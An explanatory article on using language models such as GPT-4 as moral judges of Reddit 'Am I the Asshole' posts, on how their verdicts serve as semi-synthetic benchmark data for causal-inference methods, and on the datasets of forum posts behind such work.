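# Large Language Models as Simulated Moral Judges and as Sources of Causal Benchmark Data

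## Why a language model is asked to judge moral stories

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to text. A researcher can give it a person's account of a family quarrel, ask who was at fault, then change one detail, such as the narrator's gender, and ask again. Researchers use the resulting pairs of verdicts to study the models, and some also hope to learn about people from them. The pairs also serve as test data for statistical methods that estimate cause and effect.

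Causal inference methods are hard to test. A program that labels photographs can be tested on photographs whose correct labels are already known. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, point out that causal researchers rarely have known answers to test against, because every real case shows one outcome and hides the alternative. If a vaccinated woman stays healthy through the winter, nobody can observe what would have happened to her without the vaccine. The statistician Paul Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference" in 1986. So when a method estimates that a treatment raises an outcome by ten points, the data behind the estimate cannot show whether ten is right.

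### The vocabulary, on one example

Suppose 200 people post accounts of conflicts, readers score each author from 0 (blameless) to 100 (entirely at fault), and we want to know whether angrier stories get their authors blamed more. The score is the outcome, Y. The anger in the text is the treatment, T, meaning the feature whose effect we want to know. It equals 1 for an angry story and 0 for a calm one. Each story has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the score it would get if told angrily, and Y(0), the score it would get if told calmly. The effect of anger on that story's score is Y(1) − Y(0). The author wrote only one version, so only one of the two scores is recorded.

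Averaging the difference over all stories gives the average treatment effect (ATE), E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. Averaging it within a subgroup, such as stories on one topic, gives the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], where X denotes the covariates, the background features recorded for each story. The ATE can hide variation in the effect. Cinelli and colleagues describe a treatment that helps half of its recipients and harms the other half, with an average effect of zero.

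The figures below are invented, and they include both potential outcomes, which no real dataset would.

| Topic | Angry stories | Calm stories | Mean blame if angry | Mean blame if calm | Effect of anger (CATE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A partner's infidelity | 80 | 20 | 25 | 20 | +5 |
| Household chores | 20 | 80 | 65 | 50 | +15 |

Anger raises blame on both topics, and the ATE is +10. But an analyst who only compares the angry stories with the calm ones finds a mean of 33 for the angry and 44 for the calm, and concludes that anger *lowers* blame by 11 points. The comparison is misleading because people whose partners have cheated tend to write angrily, and readers seldom blame them whatever their tone. The topic is a confounder because it influences both the treatment (anger) and the outcome (blame).

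The usual notation distinguishes the two comparisons. P(Y | T = 1) is the distribution of scores among stories that happen to be angry, and it comes from observational data, in which the treatment stays as it occurred. P(Y | do(T = 1)) is the distribution we would get if we made every story angry and changed nothing else, and observing it directly requires interventional data. In the table, the mean for angry stories is 33 under the first and 45 under the second, because the intervention applies to both topics equally while the naturally angry stories are mostly about infidelity. A third, counterfactual question is what one particular story would have scored in its other version. *Position* (Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues, 2025) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in treating association, intervention and counterfactual as three separate levels of question, and notes that no real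 dataset exists for grading answers to counterfactual questions.

With the right covariates, an analyst can sometimes estimate the effect of an intervention from observational data. One method uses the propensity, which is the probability of receiving the treatment given the covariates. Here the propensity of anger is 0.8 for infidelity stories and 0.2 for stories about chores. The analyst weights each story by one over the probability of the treatment it actually had, so the 80 angry infidelity stories count 1.25 times each and the 20 angry chore stories count five times each. Both topics then have a total weight of 100, and the weighted mean for angry stories is 45. The same calculation gives 35 for calm stories, and the difference is the true effect of 10.

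This works only under assumptions. Marmarelis, Ver Steeg and colleagues (2023), in *Ensembled Prediction Intervals for Causal Outcomes Under Hidden Confounding*, the paper that introduced the first causal benchmark built on a language model's moral verdicts, start from the customary three:

- **No interference between units.** The anger in one story has no influence on the score of another. Human readers can break this rule, since someone fresh from a furious post may find the next one mild. A language model that receives each story in a separate prompt carries nothing over.
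- **Overlap.** Every story has some chance of being angry and some chance of being calm. If all the infidelity stories were angry, no amount of weighting could supply the calm ones.
- **Ignorability.** Among stories with the same covariates, the treatment is independent of the potential outcomes: {Y(0), Y(1)} ⊥ T | X. In other words, the covariates capture all the confounding.

The ignorability assumption causes most of the difficulty. Suppose the data record each story's topic but not how badly the author behaved, and guilty authors take care to sound calm. Weighting by topic then leaves a bias that can't be detected from the data. A randomised experiment avoids this problem because chance decides who gets the treatment. Without randomisation, as Cinelli and colleagues stress, the analyst relies on assumptions that no test can confirm. Marmarelis and colleagues designed their method for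 data that violate ignorability to a limited degree, so it returns an interval for each outcome instead of a single number. Checking whether the interval contains the right answer again requires knowing that answer.

### Where the missing outcome comes from

A real experiment is one source of truth. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde replaced the control group in a randomised trial of a job-training programme with people from unrelated surveys. He found that the standard regression methods of the day then gave estimates very different from the trial's own. His study was very influential, but trials are expensive and often unethical, and even a perfect one gives only group averages. It cannot show what would have happened to any one person under the other treatment.

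The more common answer is a semi-synthetic benchmark, which combines real covariates with simulated outcomes. The researcher writes a formula for the outcome. For the stories above it might be

Y = 20 + 30·C + 5·T + 10·T·C + noise,

where C is 1 for a story about chores and 0 for one about infidelity. This formula generates every blame score in the table. It yields both potential outcomes for each story, so the researcher can hide one of them, hand the rest to the method under test, and compare the method's estimate with the truth. The best-known example, IHDP, puts simulated outcomes on top of data from a trial with premature infants, and it remains in use: *B-SLIM* (2026) tests its estimator on 100 versions of IHDP that share the same children and the same treatments and differ only in the simulated outcomes. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026), a comparison of large pre-trained networks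 for causal estimation, also settles on semi-synthetic data, on the grounds that observational data lack counterfactuals and fully synthetic data often oversimplify.

The weakness of such a benchmark is that the researcher decides what is true in it. In *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, Curth and van der Schaar (2021) changed the IHDP formula slightly, so that the treatment added a simple linear amount to the outcome. This reversed almost every conclusion about which methods did better. Poinsot and colleagues, who defend synthetic experiments as indispensable, concede that simulated outcomes reflect the researchers' assumptions and can contain only the features researchers know how to model.

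Marmarelis and colleagues proposed having a language model supply the outcome instead. A judge model reads the story and gives a moral verdict, which is Y. A person or a second model then rewrites the story without the anger, and the judge model reads the new version. Its second verdict stands in for the other potential outcome. The rule that connects anger, topic and blame is far too complicated for anyone to write, but anyone with access to the judge model can query it again under a treatment they choose, as do(T) requires. Marmarelis and colleagues describe the truth in their benchmark as "unknown but probeable".

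Probing has its own difficulties. A judge model can give different answers to the same prompt, so part of any difference between the two verdicts may be chance. The edit must remove only the anger, which is harder in prose than in numerical data. Deleting "I was furious because he lied again", for example, also removes the fact that he lied again. A judge model is still only one outcome process. The reversal that Curth and van der Schaar found could happen here too, with one method doing better than another on one model's verdicts and worse on a different model's. The benchmark's advantage is that no inventor of a causal method designed the process, so nobody could bias it towards their own method, knowingly or not.

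Language models can also generate a benchmark's covariates rather than its outcomes. *A Technical Exploration of Causal Inference with Hybrid LLM Synthetic Data* (2025) does this, and uses separately estimated statistical models for the treatment and the outcome. It estimates the reference value for the effect on a synthetic sample of 50,000. Using a language model for the covariates makes the people in the data more realistic, but the outcome again comes from a statistical model that the researchers chose.

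### The forum, and earlier machine verdicts

The stories come mostly from r/AmItheAsshole (AITA), a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict from their own lives and strangers judge whether they were at fault. Commenters use five labels (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*): YTA ("you're the asshole") means the author is at fault, NTA ("not the asshole") means the other party is, ESH ("everyone sucks here") means everyone is, NAH ("no assholes here") means no one is, and INFO means more information is needed. Votes on the comments determine the forum's verdict. The posts suit causal work because each is a self-contained text that a researcher can edit and comes with a human verdict. The forum is also large enough that Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) could analyse 369,161 posts and 11 million comments in *A large-scale investigation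 of everyday moral dilemmas*. They caution that Reddit's users are younger than the general population, and that asking whether someone is "the asshole" may draw judgments of character more than of an act.

People asked machines for moral verdicts before anyone used the answers in causal research, though the early systems are now only of historical interest. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released the ETHICS dataset with *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). It covers justice, duty, virtue, utility and commonsense morality, and its longer commonsense stories came from AITA. In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model trained for moral judgment and described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Visitors to its public website soon found that Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, but not $15 billion. Carnegie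 Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports this, as well as racist and sexist verdicts and a disclaimer that the site added within days. In April 2022 the artist Morry Kolman and the developer Alex Petros launched a bot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, further trained on AITA posts. According to Tech Brew's *Fan of r/AmItheAsshole?*, they trained one version on all the posts, one only on posts where the forum had blamed the poster, and one only on posts where it had cleared the poster. The version trained on blame condemned a user for bringing soup to a sick friend. Kolman and Petros intended such results, because they wanted to show how much a model's verdicts depend on its training data. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the journal version of the Delphi paper, that millions of people already relied on chatbots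 and similar systems to help them make decisions.

### Three readings of a verdict

Suppose a judge model gives a man who skipped his sister's wedding a score of 62 out of 100. That score can be a fact about the model, a prediction of what people would say, or a claim about what is right. Each interpretation needs a different kind of evidence.

A verdict can be read as a fact about how a model responded to a particular text and instruction. Establishing that fact takes little more than a log of the model version, the text, the instruction and the score. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva object that evaluations tend to use a single set-up and then treat the verdict as a property of the model, when a different prompt format might have produced another one. Testing a causal method requires only facts about the model's responses. If the judge model adds ten points of blame for anger, a good method should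 recover that ten-point effect, whether or not human readers react the same way.

If we read 62 as a prediction about people, surveys or forum votes can show that it is wrong, provided somebody specifies which people. Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023), in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, specified this in the prompt, which asked what "a normal (American) person" would think. Cinelli and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, in which researchers run whole experiments on artificial agents instead of human subjects. They see promise in its speed and fewer ethical obstacles, but regard performance in realistic settings as an open question. The angry stories are an extra difficulty because a model could agree with readers about every story as told and still react more strongly to anger than they do. Agreement on the existing versions doesn't show that the model and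 readers would agree on versions nobody has written.

The moral claim would be that the man really did wrong. Researchers cannot establish that from logs or surveys, or from a model that predicts majority opinion perfectly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva observe that "correctness" is undefined for such judgments, so a researcher cannot dismiss a changed verdict as noise around a true value. Rodionov and colleagues think GPT-4 predicts human moral judgments well, but they see a substantial gap between predicting such judgments and acting ethically. Marmarelis and colleagues wrote that GPT-4's verdicts in their benchmark "must not be confused with anything approximating proper moral judgments". They were also cautious about the factual claim, warning that the biases they had isolated in contrived experiments might not be the biases GPT-4 has in general.

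## The first benchmark: GPT-4's verdicts on Reddit posts

Marmarelis, Ver Steeg and colleagues built the benchmark for *Tighter Prediction Intervals for Causal Outcomes Under Hidden Confounding* (2023) to test their method, which predicts an interval for each outcome when a confounder is missing from the data. Two of their three tests used simulated outcomes. In the third, GPT-4 supplied the outcomes by judging posts from AITA. In 2024 they presented a revised version at a conference on causal learning, describing the same Reddit results more cautiously.

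### The stories, the judge and the treatment

The posts came from a public dataset that the data scientist Elle O'Brien describes in *AITA for making this?*. O'Brien collected posts from the forum's start in 2012 to January 1, 2020, and kept those with a score of at least 3 and a standard verdict. About 63,000 remained after cleaning. Marmarelis and colleagues needed posts that reveal the author's gender, and found 11,862. They kept 9,000 of these as observational data, using 8,000 to train their prediction models and 1,000 for validation. The other 2,862 became the test set, in which they set the author's gender themselves before GPT-4 read the story.

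The judge was gpt-4-0314, the version of GPT-4 from March 2023. Its instructions were to act as an average person and a "subjective moral arbiter" on the forum, and to score each story from 1 (noble) to 99 (atrocious). A score of 49 meant complete neutrality, which the instructions described as rare. They also included two sample answers, 90 for being mean for no reason and 10 for tipping a waiter more than usual. Both samples are single sentences with an obvious answer, so they help fix the ends of the scale but leave GPT-4 to decide how to score the middle, where most real quarrels belong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva instead ask for one of the forum's five labels and a paragraph of explanation. A single number is easier to model, but it can't show whether everyone in a story behaved badly or only its author did.

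The treatment was the poster's gender, exaggerated by a change of age. AITA users often give their age and gender in brackets, as in "I (24F)". Marmarelis and colleagues kept the gender in the observational posts but changed the age to 30 for every man (T = 0) and 70 for every woman (T = 1), to strengthen the bias in GPT-4's verdicts.

That choice is defensible for testing a causal method, which only has to recover the effect of changing age and sex together, and that change is the same for every story. But it's a poor design for learning about gender. If GPT-4 judges the 70-year-old woman more leniently, the reason may be her age, her sex or the combination, and nobody can tell which without also asking about young women and old men.

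The invented ages could also make some stories absurd. For example, a 19-year-old woman might describe a quarrel with her mother (45F) about a curfew. If only the author's age is changed, the story is about a 70-year-old woman whose mother is 45. Only the women's stories use the age 70, which is usually further from the author's real age than 30 is, because Reddit's users are young. Some of the difference between the two groups could therefore be GPT-4's response to stories that no longer make sense.

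### What the data leave out

The prediction models received the author's gender and a topic embedding, but not the text of the post. The embedding is a list of five numbers, computed so that posts on similar subjects get similar values. It can indicate that a post is about a wedding, but probably not whether the author arrived late or threw a drink at the bride.

That omission matters if men and women who post about weddings have, on average, behaved differently, because the author's conduct is then a hidden confounder and ignorability fails. If the men have usually done something worse, a model trained on the women's stories learns the verdicts GPT-4 gives to women who behaved as those women did. It will therefore predict too lenient a verdict for a man's story when the narrator is changed to a woman.

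In their other two tests, Marmarelis and colleagues introduced the hidden confounding themselves. In one, they withheld IHDP's 19 yes-or-no covariates from every method. In the other, they computed 64 confounders from gene activity in blood cells, gave the methods 32 of them, and generated the outcome with a random quadratic formula. They added no confounding to the Reddit data. Any that exists there comes from who posts about what, as in a real study, but its strength is unknown. A method could do well on the benchmark just because the five topic numbers and the other inputs happened to capture most of the confounding.

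### Putting a limit on a hidden confounder

An analyst who has no data on a confounder can't adjust for it, but can still ask how far a confounder of a given strength could distort the estimate. This is called sensitivity analysis. It goes back to the 1950s debate over smoking, when Jerome Cornfield and colleagues argued that a hidden cause would have to be unrealistically strong to explain away the link between smoking and lung cancer.

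Marmarelis and colleagues used a version called the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2018), in *Interval Estimation of Individual-Level Causal Effects Under Unobserved Confounding*, define it with two propensities. The nominal propensity, e, depends only on the recorded covariates. The complete propensity, written e\* here, also takes account of the potential outcome, which stands in for everything the data omit. The model assumes that the odds from the two never differ by more than a factor Γ (gamma):

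1/Γ ≤ [e\*/(1 − e\*)] ÷ [e/(1 − e)] ≤ Γ

If Γ = 1, the two propensities are equal and there is no hidden confounding. If instead Γ = 2 and women wrote 40% of the posts on some topic, then e = 0.4 and the odds of a female author are 2 to 3. Also knowing the score GPT-4 would give a post with a woman as narrator could at most double or halve those odds, so e\* lies between 0.25 and 0.57.

The next step turns this into limits on the outcome. The analyst can observe how scores are distributed among stories that women wrote. The target is the distribution that would result if every story on the topic had a female narrator. By Bayes' rule, the second distribution equals the first multiplied, at each score, by a weight w = e/e\*. Putting the limits on e\* into this ratio gives

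e + (1 − e)/Γ ≤ w ≤ e + Γ(1 − e).

With e = 0.4 and Γ = 2, the lower limit is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and the upper limit is 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6. Suppose 10% of the women's stories scored above 80. If all the stories were retold with a woman as narrator, the share above 80 could then be between 7% and 16%. Both limits approach 1 as e approaches 1, because the women's stories then make up nearly all the stories.

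The second equation in the original has these two expressions in the wrong order, with the larger one as the lower limit. The 2023 version has their reciprocals instead, which would be 0.63 and 1.43 in the example. The limits above come from multiplying the formula of Kallus and colleagues by e, and they are the ones to use in new code.

Γ has to come from outside the data. Marmarelis and colleagues mention subject knowledge and data-driven rules of thumb, and suggest that an analyst who has neither can still rank effects by how robust each is to hidden confounding. A common complaint is that the resulting intervals are too wide to be informative. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for weighting estimators result in more informative bounds* (2022) traces this to the definition of the parameter, which has to cover the worst error an omitted confounder could cause. As a result, the intervals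 often include zero even when there is little confounding.

### Reweighting the predictors

The new method, Caus-Modens (short for "causal outcome intervals via modulated ensembles"), applies the weights to a group of predictors, while Kallus and colleagues apply them to the observations in the dataset. Marmarelis and colleagues trained 16 neural networks, each on its own random resample of the data and from its own random starting point. Each network returns a probability distribution for a story's verdict. Caus-Modens lets each network's weight vary between the two limits, as long as the weights average 1, whereas one would normally average the 16 distributions equally.

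To find the top of the interval, the algorithm moves weight from networks that predict low scores to networks that predict high ones, and stops when no permitted move raises the upper quantile. It finds the bottom the same way, with the directions reversed.

An invented example shows how far this can shift a prediction. It uses the mean for simplicity, although Caus-Modens uses quantiles. The networks predict scores of 41, 42, 43 and so on up to 56 for one story, so with equal weights the mean is 48.5. If each weight must lie between 0.7 and 1.6, the mean is highest when the five networks with the highest predictions get 1.6, the next gets 1.0 and the remaining ten get 0.7. This raises the mean to 50.1. The opposite weighting lowers it to 46.9.

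If all 16 networks predict 48.5 with the same spread, reweighting them leaves the interval unchanged, even at Γ = 50. This could happen in practice, because networks trained on plenty of data from the same confounded source may well agree and share the same error. An interval that reweights observations would still allow for confounding in that situation. Marmarelis and colleagues acknowledge more generally that their method relies more on the structure of its models than rival methods do, and so could suffer more if the models are wrong.

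They also prove a coverage guarantee, though it offers little reassurance at the size of ensemble they used. Let m be the number of networks, α the share of misses the analyst will tolerate, and ε any positive margin. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, the interval contains the outcome with probability above

1 − 2·exp(−mε²/2),

where β is at least α + ε. Take m = 16 and a target coverage of 70%, so α = 0.3. For the expression to reach 0.9, ε has to be about 0.61. But then β is at least 0.91, and the promise holds with a probability of 9% at best. The case for Caus-Modens therefore depends on how it performs in tests.

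The competing methods use conformal prediction. A conformal method holds out some of the data, measures its prediction errors there, and makes new intervals wide enough to have covered the required share of the held-out outcomes. Hidden confounding complicates this because the errors on observed cases may not resemble the errors on cases whose treatment has been changed. *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects* (Yin, Shi, Wang and Blei, 2021) calculates how much the confounding permitted by Γ could change the weight of each held-out error, then builds an interval that allows for that uncertainty. *Sensitivity analysis of individual treatment effects* (Jin, Ren and Candès) constructs a separate interval for each assumed strength of confounding.

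These methods rely less on the predictor, but their guarantee depends on having the right propensity. *Conformal Prediction for Causal Effects of Continuous Treatments* (Schröder, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) has since removed that requirement for treatments that vary by degree, such as a dose. Marmarelis and colleagues gave the strongest competing conformal method the same 16 networks, so that differences in prediction quality would not decide the comparison.

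### Why the verdicts contain artificial noise

Marmarelis and colleagues presumably planned at first to predict GPT-4's verdict from the narrator's gender and the post's content, but they decided that GPT-4's process was too complex for a small model to learn from a few thousand examples. Instead, they added random noise to GPT-4's verdict and gave the result to the predictor along with the gender and the topic. The predictor had to recover the original verdict. Knowing the narrator's gender should help if GPT-4 is biased. For example, if a noisy score could have come from either a 55 or a 60, and GPT-4 tends to be harsher on young men, then 60 is a slightly better guess for a young man.

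They first rescaled each score to lie between 0 and 1 and took its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the ends of the scale so that a normal distribution fits better. On that scale, the standard deviation was 0.62 for the clean verdicts and 0.5 for the added noise. If GPT-4 scored a story at 50, the predictor would therefore typically receive a score between 38 and 62.

On new posts, the predictors removed 40% of the variance of the noise that the researchers had added to the verdicts. A predictor with no knowledge of topic or gender would have done almost as well. The clean verdicts have a variance of 0.62² = 0.384 and the noise has a variance of 0.25, for a total of 0.634. Moving every noisy verdict 39% of the way (0.25/0.634) towards the overall mean minimises the expected error and reduces the error variance by 39%. On these rounded figures, gender and topic together account for about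 one percentage point of the improvement.

GPT-4 apparently read the test posts only after the change of narrator, so the noisy verdict on each post would already include the effect of the new narrator. An analyst with a real causal question has no such noisy measurement of the counterfactual outcome. The benchmark is easier than the problem it represents in this respect, although it is equally easy for every method.

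### What the experiment found

To compare the methods, Marmarelis and colleagues looked for the smallest Γ between 1 and 50 at which each method's intervals contained a target share of the true test verdicts, then measured the intervals' width. An analyst could not choose Γ this way in practice, because it requires knowing the true outcomes. It is still a reasonable way to rank the methods, since each has the same advantage.

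At a coverage target of 70%, Caus-Modens needed slightly narrower intervals than the best conformal method. One of the two measures of width was the share of all GPT-4 verdicts that fell inside the interval. An interval that ignored the story would have to contain 70% of them. For posts whose author both GPT-4 and Reddit cleared, the share was 36% for Caus-Modens and 38% for the best conformal method. For the other three combinations of verdicts, the shares were 38% against 39%, 39% against 41%, and 35% against 37%. The advantage is consistent but small, so the paper's change of wording from "markedly more informative" in the 2023 version to "consistently more informative" in the 2024 version seems right.

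The difference was larger on the IHDP test. Caus-Modens reached the 99% target in all ten versions of the data, and the conformal method in only five. The dataset has only 747 people, and the conformal method had to set aside part of its training data to measure its errors.

On the Reddit data, a conformal variant that made no allowance for confounding often fell short of its 70% target. A method that aims at exactly 70% will land a little below it about half the time by chance, and this variant had no Γ to raise. The shortfalls therefore don't prove that the posts contain serious hidden confounding.

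Two further results concern GPT-4's bias. The first is an average treatment effect of −0.07 (p < 0.05), meaning that GPT-4 blamed the 70-year-old women less than the 30-year-old men. Marmarelis and colleagues don't give the unit. If the effect is on the logit scale, which they used to model the verdicts, it is just under two points out of 100 for a story with a verdict near the middle of the scale. If it is on the 0-to-1 scale, it is seven points.

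How the figure was estimated is a bigger problem than its unit. It comes from a doubly robust estimator, not from asking GPT-4 about the same story twice and averaging the differences. The estimator combines a model of the outcome with a model of the propensity and gives the right answer if either model is right, provided there are no hidden confounders. If the men in the dataset had behaved worse than the women in ways the topic numbers miss, the estimate of GPT-4's bias would include some of that difference. The rest of the paper is about what to do when there are hidden confounders.

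The team used a language model as the judge so that they could get verdicts on the same story under both treatments. But they reached OpenAI's usage limit before GPT-4 had judged the test stories both ways, so they evaluated the methods on the version with the old woman as narrator. In their view the limit "did not hinder the benchmark", though it prevented a thorough analysis of the causal system. It didn't hinder the interval comparison, which needs only one version of each story. But it did hinder the evaluation of the average effect, because without paired verdicts nobody could check the estimate of −0.07 against the truth.

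The other result on bias compares how much two intervals overlap for each post, one with the young man as narrator and one with the old woman. Less overlap suggests a bigger difference between them. At 70% coverage, Caus-Modens gave less overlap than its main rival for 20% of the posts and the same overlap for the rest. Marmarelis and colleagues think this suggests that their method detects more of GPT-4's gender bias. The lower overlap could also come from narrower intervals, which tend to overlap less whatever the true difference is. Without both verdicts on each story, we cannot tell whether the extra separation was real.

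### Agreement with Reddit

Marmarelis and colleagues also compared GPT-4's verdicts with the forum's, after reducing both to two categories.

| | Reddit: author not at fault | Reddit: author at fault |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4: not at fault** | 1,303 | 276 |
| **GPT-4: at fault** | 430 | 250 |

The two agree on 1,553 of 2,259 posts, or 69%. Much of that agreement would occur by chance, because both clear most authors. GPT-4 cleared 69.9% and Reddit 76.7%, so two judges with those habits who paid no attention to the stories would agree on 0.699 × 0.767 + 0.301 × 0.233 = 60.6% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the judges actually fill:

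κ = (0.687 − 0.606)/(1 − 0.606) ≈ 0.21

A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A program that answered "not at fault" to every post would have a kappa of 0, yet it would match Reddit 77% of the time, eight percentage points more often than GPT-4. GPT-4 blamed fewer than half of the posters whom Reddit blamed (250 of 526).

Some of the disagreement must come from the set-up, because GPT-4 was given an invented age for each author while Reddit's readers saw the real one. The cut-off between the two categories was also a choice. With a cut-off at the midpoint of the scale, GPT-4 would have condemned many more authors than it cleared, which Marmarelis and colleagues attribute to Reddit's higher bar for calling someone an asshole. They say they set the cut-off so that GPT-4 and Reddit would blame equal shares of authors, but in the table GPT-4 blames 30% and Reddit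 23%, and they don't explain the gap. They also don't explain why the table covers only 2,259 of the 2,862 posts in the test set, though the usage limit may be the reason.

The low agreement doesn't matter for testing causal methods, but it is a reason not to use these particular scores to predict what people would say. The 2024 version says not to consider them an approximation of human moral judgements.

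### Realistic outcomes that can be queried again

Marmarelis and colleagues defend the design by arguing that its outcomes are realistic and that researchers can query the judge again under a new treatment. Both are advantages over a formula like the one in their gene test. The added noise weakened the first advantage, since much of what the methods had to predict was random error of a known size, and the unfinished queries limited the second. Neither problem is inherent in the design, and a larger budget and a stronger predictor would have mostly solved them. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2024) later used a language model to judge AITA posts again, this time with changes to the text itself.

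OpenAI shut down gpt-4-0314, the model that judged the posts, on March 26, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. OpenAI sometimes arranges dedicated access to a retired model, but ordinary researchers can no longer ask this one to judge a new version of a story. Marmarelis and colleagues released their processed data, so anyone can still test a method on the verdicts they recorded. The verdicts they were unable to collect would now have to come from a different model, whose bias may be different. OpenAI suggested GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 as a replacement, but it plans to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026.

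## Choosing the posts

OpenAI has retired the judge model of the first benchmark, but the stories are still available. A new study can choose among several larger collections of AITA posts, which differ in the posts they leave out and what they record as the crowd's verdict.

### How the forum reaches a verdict

Authors post a story under a title that begins with AITA or WIBTA ("would I be the asshole"). Readers comment with one of the five labels, and other readers vote the comments up or down. After 18 hours, a bot finds the comment with the highest score (upvotes minus downvotes) and attaches that comment's label to the post (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022, *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas*). Reddit calls the attached label a flair, and many studies use it as the verdict.

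The top comment alone therefore determines the flair. Suppose the top comment says NTA and has a score of 900, while three others say YTA and have scores of 400, 350 and 300. The flair is NTA, even though the YTA scores total 1,050. One reader can upvote several comments, so neither total is a count of people.

An early comment also has an advantage. *amitheasshole flairs* reproduces the bot's statistics for November 2022 to April 2023, in which the top comment appeared an average of 14.5 minutes after the post. It then had most of the 18 hours to collect votes, and people who arrived later could read it before voting. The forum reserves downvotes for spam and off-topic remarks (Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales, 2024, *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender*), so a reader who disagrees with a comment is supposed to upvote a different one. The flair is only the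 label on the most popular comment among whoever turned up, whereas a pollster would sample a chosen population and ask each person separately.

Researchers who have the comments can count votes in other ways. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) treats each direct reply to a post as one vote. Betti and colleagues add up the scores of the comments with each label. Yudkin and colleagues weight each comment by its upvotes and calculate the share that blames the post's author. Ignoring the upvotes gives nearly the same result (r = 0.96). Unlike the flair, a share distinguishes a 51% majority from a 99% one.

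However, shares are noisy when few people comment. The median story in SCRUPLES, Lourie and colleagues' dataset, has eight judgments. If 60% of the forum's commenters would clear an author, a majority of eight chosen at random would clear the author only 59% of the time. The eight would tie 23% of the time and blame the author 17% of the time. A judge model that disagrees with such a label may therefore still agree with most of the forum's commenters.

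Yudkin and colleagues also compared the forum with other people. About three online participants judged each of 5,090 posts, and their verdicts correlated with Reddit's at r = 0.59. Some of the disagreement is due to chance because each post had so few raters. The researchers then asked 510 adults, sampled to match the US census, to describe a time when they had worried about being in the wrong, and had other participants judge the stories. Across 29 types of dilemma, the correlation with the forum was 0.73 for how common each type was and 0.68 for how harshly people judged it. Because these last two correlations are between averages, they are better evidence that AITA shows which kinds of conduct Americans condemn than that a single post's flair reflects national opinion of it.

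### The main collections

The dataset behind the first benchmark is the easiest to use but contains the least data. O'Brien started with about 355,000 posts, and the minimum score requirement alone removed more than two thirds of them. O'Brien did not collect comments, so the flair on each post is the only human judgment in the dataset.

SCRUPLES has the counts for all five labels. Nguyen and colleagues offer more posts and sort most of them into 47 topics, such as family and money, which suits a study of effects within subgroups. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) draws its dilemmas from their collection. Yudkin and colleagues' collection is larger still and classifies posts by what the author may have done wrong. Commenters were harshest on cheating, with 45% of the weighted judgments negative, and mildest on failing to do something that a relative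 or partner expected, with 24%. People coded only the 5,090 posts mentioned above. A trained model assigned the types for the rest, so covariates based on these types will include the model's errors.

Some datasets from 2025 serve a single purpose. *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2025) uses 847 top-rated posts, with verdicts balanced almost evenly across the set and contested cases removed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) uses 2,000 posts where the top comment blamed the poster, to test whether models would excuse the poster.

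| Source | Posts | Period | Main filters | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien | about 63,000 | 2012 to January 2020 | Score of 3 or more | Mostly NTA or NAH |
| Lourie and colleagues | 32,766 | November 2018 to April 2019 | Original text recoverable | 35% of individual judgments blame the author |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 108,307 | June 2013 to April 2020 | At least 50 words and 10 comments | 65% NTA in 2018, 55% in 2019 |
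| Betti and colleagues | 33,421 | 2014 to 2020 | Author states age and gender | 22% of authors blamed |
| Yudkin and colleagues | 369,161 | April 2018 to July 2021 | At least 5 comments | 31% negative on average |
| *amitheasshole flairs* | about 42,000 | November 2022 to April 2023 | Bot's records, no text | 72% NTA, 20% YTA or ESH |
| Li and colleagues | 847 | 2018 to 2025 | Top-rated, uncontested | 54% YTA |
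| *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* | 2,000 | Earlier collections | YTA only | 100% YTA |

Unless researchers balance the labels on purpose, most authors are judged not at fault. Plain accuracy then favours a program that labels every author not at fault, as it did when Marmarelis and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Reddit. The size of the advantage depends on the collection. On the posts in the bot's records with a clear verdict either way, such a program would score 79%. A judge model that correctly labels 75% of the blameless authors and 75% of the guilty ones would score 75%. On the 847 posts of Li and colleagues, the model would still score 75%, but the program would score 46%. On the 2,000 YTA posts, the program would score zero, and a program that labels every author at fault would score 100%. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting the two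 success rates separately or by averaging them, which gives the model 75% and both programs 50%.

### Which stories are missing

People who post on AITA are self-selected, and many seem to expect acquittal. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2020) describes a parody forum, "Am I the Angel", that mocks posters who want praise, and quotes a user who thinks most posters feel guilty and want relief. Either motive would help explain why so few are found at fault. Among posters who state their age and gender, the median age is 22 and 65% are women.

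Moderators then remove a large and changing share of the posts. In *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, Reagle (2023) checked 1,000 AITA posts from March of three years. Moderators had removed 14% of the posts from 2018, 47% from 2020 and 78% from 2022. A surviving post from 2022 has therefore passed a much stricter selection than one from 2018. The share of NTA verdicts rose from 55% in 2019 to 72% in the winter of 2022–23, but the flairs alone can't show whether the readers, the posters or the moderators had changed.

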